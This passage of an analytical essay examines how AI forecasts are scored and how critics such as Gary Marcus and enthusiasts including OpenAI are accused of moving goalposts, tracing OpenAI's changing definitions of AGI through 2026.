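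Luu excluded one apparent failure. A Reddit user had mocked Zitron for predicting that OpenAI would collapse within two years, but Zitron had actually written that it would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu gave no credit for this either, since a company that spends more than it earns has few other choices.

Safe predictions like that one can make an ordinary average misleading. Luu mentions the Brier score, a common measure that squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Ten wrong predictions made with 99% confidence average 0.98, which is very poor, but adding 990 correct ones made at 99.99% lowers the average to about 0.01, which looks very good. Under the formula with p and q, those 990 predictions add nothing if a neutral forecaster was equally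 sure, and the ten wrong ones still count in full.

The formula also has a problem with forecasters like Zitron, because Luu reads some of his statements as claims of at least 99.9999% certainty. Against a neutral 50%, one wrong prediction at that level scores about −19, compared with −5.6 at 99%. Angry phrasing could then determine the whole score, so it is sensible to cap p at 99% unless the forecaster has stated a number or placed a bet.

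Luu also examined Zitron's reasoning, which a score for outcomes doesn't measure. On Meta, Zitron had relied on an outside estimate that Facebook was losing users. Most other estimates showed growth, and a small loss of users would not have shown that the company was dying. A forecaster can be right by luck or wrong despite good reasoning, so a reader deciding whether to trust the next prediction should look at the argument as well as the result.

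A review by one person has weaknesses too. Luu plainly has a low opinion of Zitron, and he admits that reading so many bad arguments made him careless. He corrected one entry after a reader pointed out that a prediction he had applied to GPT-5 was probably about GPT-4.5. He thinks a team of independent raters would do better but doubts that anyone would want the job. Scorers can also differ widely. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil often say that 86% of his predictions came true, but Luu checked the same predictions in 2022 and found that 7% had.

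## Accusations of moving goalposts, against critics and enthusiasts

Critics and enthusiasts each accuse the other side of moving the goalposts, which means changing the standard for a claim after the evidence is in, without saying so. Scoring a prediction works only if the standard stays the same once the result is known.

It can be fair to change a standard openly. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat chess grandmasters would also be able to decide that chess was boring and that it preferred writing poetry. IBM's Deep Blue later beat the world champion but, as Scott Alexander noted, could not even play checkers. Chess was a poor test of general intelligence, so it was reasonable to look for another, provided people admitted that the prediction had failed.

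Naming a new weakness isn't moving the goalposts either, if the standard stays the same. Suppose a buyer wants a roadworthy car and complains about the brakes. Replacing the brakes doesn't make the car roadworthy if the steering is also faulty. The seller can fairly complain only if the buyer had said the brakes were the only problem, or keeps changing what "roadworthy" means.

### The charge against the critics

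In *My Bet*, Alexander described a repeating cycle. A company releases an AI that does amazing things. Somebody, "usually Gary Marcus", shows that it fails at trivial tasks and argues that those tasks require true intelligence, not clever pattern matching. Within a few years a bigger pattern matcher does them easily. The objectors then find slightly harder tasks that it fails and argue that these new tasks require true intelligence. As evidence, Alexander cited the results he got when he reran Marcus's old prompts on a newer GPT-3.

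Alexander stressed that this did not prove Marcus wrong. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, would answer "Hello" with "Hello" even in the middle of an hour-long conversation. A programmer could easily fix that, and critics would still be right that ELIZA had nothing like human intelligence. So the greeting was never good evidence of what ELIZA lacked, and Alexander thought the same of Marcus's examples.

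Marcus replied that "The overall goalposts have remained the same" and that they were all in *Rebooting AI*, which went to press before he and Davis had heard of GPT-2. In his defence, the standard was reliable, general understanding, and new examples changed only how it was tested. Older texts support this. In 2014, years before GPT-2, Marcus wanted AI that could "read a newspaper as well as a human can". The complaint is just as old, since Chopra (2014) objected in *Artificial Intelligence and Real Understanding* that sceptics like Marcus always find some ability that only "true AI" would have.

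The defence doesn't cover how Marcus used the examples, though. He took failures as evidence that language models lack a model of the world, but did not take later successes as evidence that they have one. Probability theory doesn't allow this. If M is the hypothesis that a system has a world model, then

P(M) = P(M | pass) × P(pass) + P(M | fail) × P(fail).

P(M) is a weighted average of the probabilities of M after a pass and after a failure, so if failing a test makes M less likely, passing it must make M more likely. If M starts at 30%, the model has an even chance of passing, and a failure would lower M to 20%, then a pass must raise it to 40%. Marcus could answer that a pass is weak evidence if the model had seen his published examples, but newer models have also done better on new questions.

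The critics have admitted they were wrong about at least one test with a clear pass mark. Researchers had proposed Winograd schemas as a test of common sense. An example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where changing "big" to "small" changes what "it" refers to. Marcus wrote in December 2024 that he had been wrong about the schemas, because AI had beaten the test sooner than he expected.

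Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made a different complaint in February 2025, in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*. He argued that some of the tasks Marcus listed as impossible were ones models already did. Todd wrote that reasoning models were much better at them because they can double-check their work. If he was right, Marcus had kept the same standard but missed that newer models met it. Todd also argued that reasoning models should count, because they are still fundamentally language models with a lot of extra reinforcement learning.

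Marcus has treated reasoning models both as LLMs and as something different. In early 2025 he counted the need for techniques "besides pure LLMs" as a success for his 2022 essay. That June, when Apple's researchers reported that reasoning models failed at the Tower of Hanoi, he asked whether this was a knockout blow for LLMs. Either classification is defensible, but it shouldn't depend on whether the models succeed or fail.

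### Holding people to the same standard

Psychologists who compare animals with people have long argued about how to test the two fairly. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, warns against a bias he calls anthropofabulation, judging other minds against an exaggerated picture of human ability. Experimenters have tested children on a caregiver's lap and chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas, then compared the scores.

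Buckner thinks critics of neural networks make similar mistakes. Critics often say that networks need far more examples than people do. They might count an infant's ten minutes with a new toy as one example. But human vision takes in about ten to twelve images a second, or 6,000 to 7,200 in ten minutes, and the brain replays experiences during sleep. Buckner therefore puts the fair count in the tens of thousands.

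Buckner also distrusts adjectives such as "real" and "genuine", because a critic can give them a stricter meaning each time a system passes a test. Marcus's 2022 reply to Alexander is open to this objection, since he wrote that language models lacked "genuine comprehension" without saying what would demonstrate it. But Buckner's argument does not settle the dispute between Marcus and Alexander. He deliberately left out language, and did not resolve whether networks have the abilities Marcus cares about most, which are combining ideas in new ways, transferring what they learn to very different tasks, and understanding causes.

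Edwin Chen's company, Surge AI, gave people five prompts from Marcus's lists of failures by GPT-2 and GPT-3. It reported that seven of fifteen people had the lawyer with stained trousers wear those or another pair, while six chose the bathing suit. When the prompt described growing up in Mykonos, Hamburg or Trenton, a third of the answers did not name the obvious language, and one named Dothraki, from *Game of Thrones*. Half the people put the forgotten keys somewhere other than the pub.

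The sample was tiny, and six out of fifteen is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 16% to 68%. Surge AI also sells human evaluation to AI companies. But the main problem is that many of the people were plainly joking. One chose the bathing suit to "keep the jury's mind off the actual evidence", a joke that depends on knowing what lawyers normally wear. The trial therefore supports Alexander's objection to unfinished stories as a test, but it doesn't show that people lack common sense or that GPT-3 was joking too.

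Alexander gave a more serious example from the Soviet psychologist A. R. Luria. Luria told an Uzbek peasant that all bears are white where there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya. He then asked what colour the bears there were. The peasant had seen only black bears and would not talk about what he had not seen. He may have failed to follow the logic, or he may have refused to reason from a stranger's premises. A language model's wrong answer can be ambiguous in the same way.

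Marcus's 2008 book *Kluge* describes the human mind as clumsy and flawed, and *Gary Marcus's Kluge and the benchmark of perfection* compares the book with his critique of AI. Human failings, including those on the Tower of Hanoi, weaken the argument that a system which fails a puzzle can't reason, but they don't excuse an unreliable product.

### OpenAI's changing definitions of AGI

The best-documented case against enthusiasts is OpenAI's definition of AGI. The definition had legal force for years because, under the two companies' contract, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI had reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects most of the relevant texts.

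| Date | Source | Standard for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | OpenAI's Charter | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" |
| 2023 | Contract with Microsoft, reported in December 2024 | Able to earn early investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion |
| October 2025 | Revised contract | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent expert panel verifies it |
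| April 2026 | Amended contract | None |
| September 2026 | Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | "mission concept or spiritual concept" |

The companies had a good reason to want a number in 2023, since a court could hardly decide what "most economically valuable work" means. But profit is a strange measure of intelligence, because a narrow product could earn $100 billion while a machine that did everything better than people lost money. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the contract kept a version of the Charter's wording and added the profits as a further condition. That made the standard stricter. OpenAI kept the change private, but it had not yet claimed to have AGI, so it had no result to explain away.

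The change in 2026 is harder to defend. On 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", which removed the reason for a contractual definition of AGI. Four months later, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Siegler (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term.

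Brockman admitted that the concept of AGI was fuzzy. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide. Fortune (2026) reports that he linked the start of the AGI era to AI that can operate a computer. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports that, among other OpenAI leaders, one expected AGI by the end of the year and another put progress at 80%.

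虎嗅网 also argues that such disagreement proves AGI has not arrived, because people would stop disagreeing if it had. That doesn't follow, because people who define AGI differently could keep disagreeing about any machine, however capable. The article lists four incompatible definitions, based on economic value, learning efficiency, a profile of mental abilities, and the acceleration of research.

Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the field used to redraw the boundary after each advance to keep machines and people apart, but the leading companies now try to erase it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI arrived with the first large language models, since users could ask them to do almost anything, even if they did it badly. He thinks many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, which is a higher bar. OpenAI's leaders have also turned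 their attention to superintelligence. At the end of November, Altman and Brockman asked AI companies to agree on limits to how smart it may become, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

### Scaling and missed dates

Marcus also accuses enthusiasts of giving up on scale without admitting it. According to the description of *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”*, his World Science Festival conversation with the physicist Brian Greene, the "just scale it" hypothesis is "quietly being abandoned". But Sutskever announced the coming end of pre-training at a large conference, so the change was not quiet. "Abandoned" is also too strong, since OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its largest training run so far.

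In 2022, "scaling" usually meant training bigger models on more text. Many people now also use it to mean doing more reinforcement learning and letting models work longer before each answer. Someone who says today that scaling succeeded, without saying which kind, may be defending a different claim from the one people made in 2022.

Missed dates are easier to judge. Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 failed. Giving a later date is not moving the goalposts if the forecaster admits the first one was wrong. Marcus, in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, complained that optimists "never say they’re sorry when their predictions are wrong". "Never" is unfair, because Hinton admitted his timing on radiologists was wrong, and Alexander publicly retracted his first claim to have won the image bet.

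Alexander also recorded his own forecasts in 2022. He was 90% confident that the first widely accepted AGI would descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3. He gave a 66% chance that this would happen without a major shift to deliberately added neurosymbolic systems, and only a 40% chance that it would need no further major shift at all. Given these forecasts, critics can't fairly accuse him of having promised that scale would be enough.

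### Casey Newton and Marcus

In December 2024, the technology journalist Casey Newton argued in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* that critics fell into two groups, those who think AI is "fake and sucks" and those who think it is "real and dangerous". He associated Marcus with the first group, quoted Alexander's cycle, and pointed out that GPT-4 had answered Marcus's old prompts correctly. He argued that sceptics were "staring at the floor of AI's current abilities" while developers kept improving them.

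In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus answered that Newton had confused improvement on particular examples with success on a general class. He also denied thinking that superintelligence might never come or that language models would vanish, saying he had always held that AGI would come, just not soon, and that language models would be one tool among many. He agreed with Newton that governments should prepare now for dangerous AI, but objected that an unreliable system can be dangerous too.

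Marcus had the stronger case in the argument about what he believed. Newton conceded that Marcus "doesn’t say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly", and Karpf, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, also thought Newton had missed the point. But the image of a floor and a ceiling explains why each side thinks the other is cheating. Marcus judges a system by its floor, or how badly it can fail on an ordinary question, while enthusiasts usually point to its ceiling, such as the hardest problem it has solved. A model can therefore solve much harder problems than earlier models did without meeting Marcus's standard.

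Marcus did change his position in his second reply to Newton a few days later, where he contrasted recent slow progress with an "early period of reliable, rapid progress from 2019-2022". In March 2022 he had written that deep learning might already be approaching diminishing returns, and in June of that year he saw "zero qualitative change" between GPT-2 and GPT-3. His second reply therefore placed the start of the slowdown later than he had suspected in 2022. He acknowledged part of this in early 2025, when he admitted that his essay had not predicted another giant leap.

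### Comparing the earliest standard with the latest

A reader can check an accusation of moved goalposts by comparing the earliest and latest dated texts in which the accused person or company states the standard. If a system could meet one version of the standard and fail the other, the standard has changed. The reader can then look for a text in which the person or company admits the change.

In his 2022 definition of AGI, Marcus required reliability at least comparable to a human's, but by June 2025 he wanted the reliability of a computer. A machine that made only the mistakes a careful adult makes would meet the first standard but not the second, so he has raised his standard for reliability. He has been more consistent about breadth, and he and Brundage agreed openly and in advance on the harder tasks in their bet.

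The earliest OpenAI text is the 2018 Charter, and the latest is a remark Altman made in November 2026. 金融界's *奥特曼宣布AGI已实现？* (2026) reports that he said there was no clear line between not having AGI and having it. A widely shared clip took the remark out of context and made it look as if Altman had announced that OpenAI had reached AGI.

The Charter defines AGI, though imprecisely, as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. GPT-6 Astra does not clearly meet that definition. It scored 72.6% on a test of ordinary computer tasks, and much valuable work is physical. A system could therefore belong to Brockman's "AGI era" without meeting the Charter's definition, so the standard has fallen. Willison found no change to the Charter's wording as of April 2026, so OpenAI's president is not applying the company's official definition.
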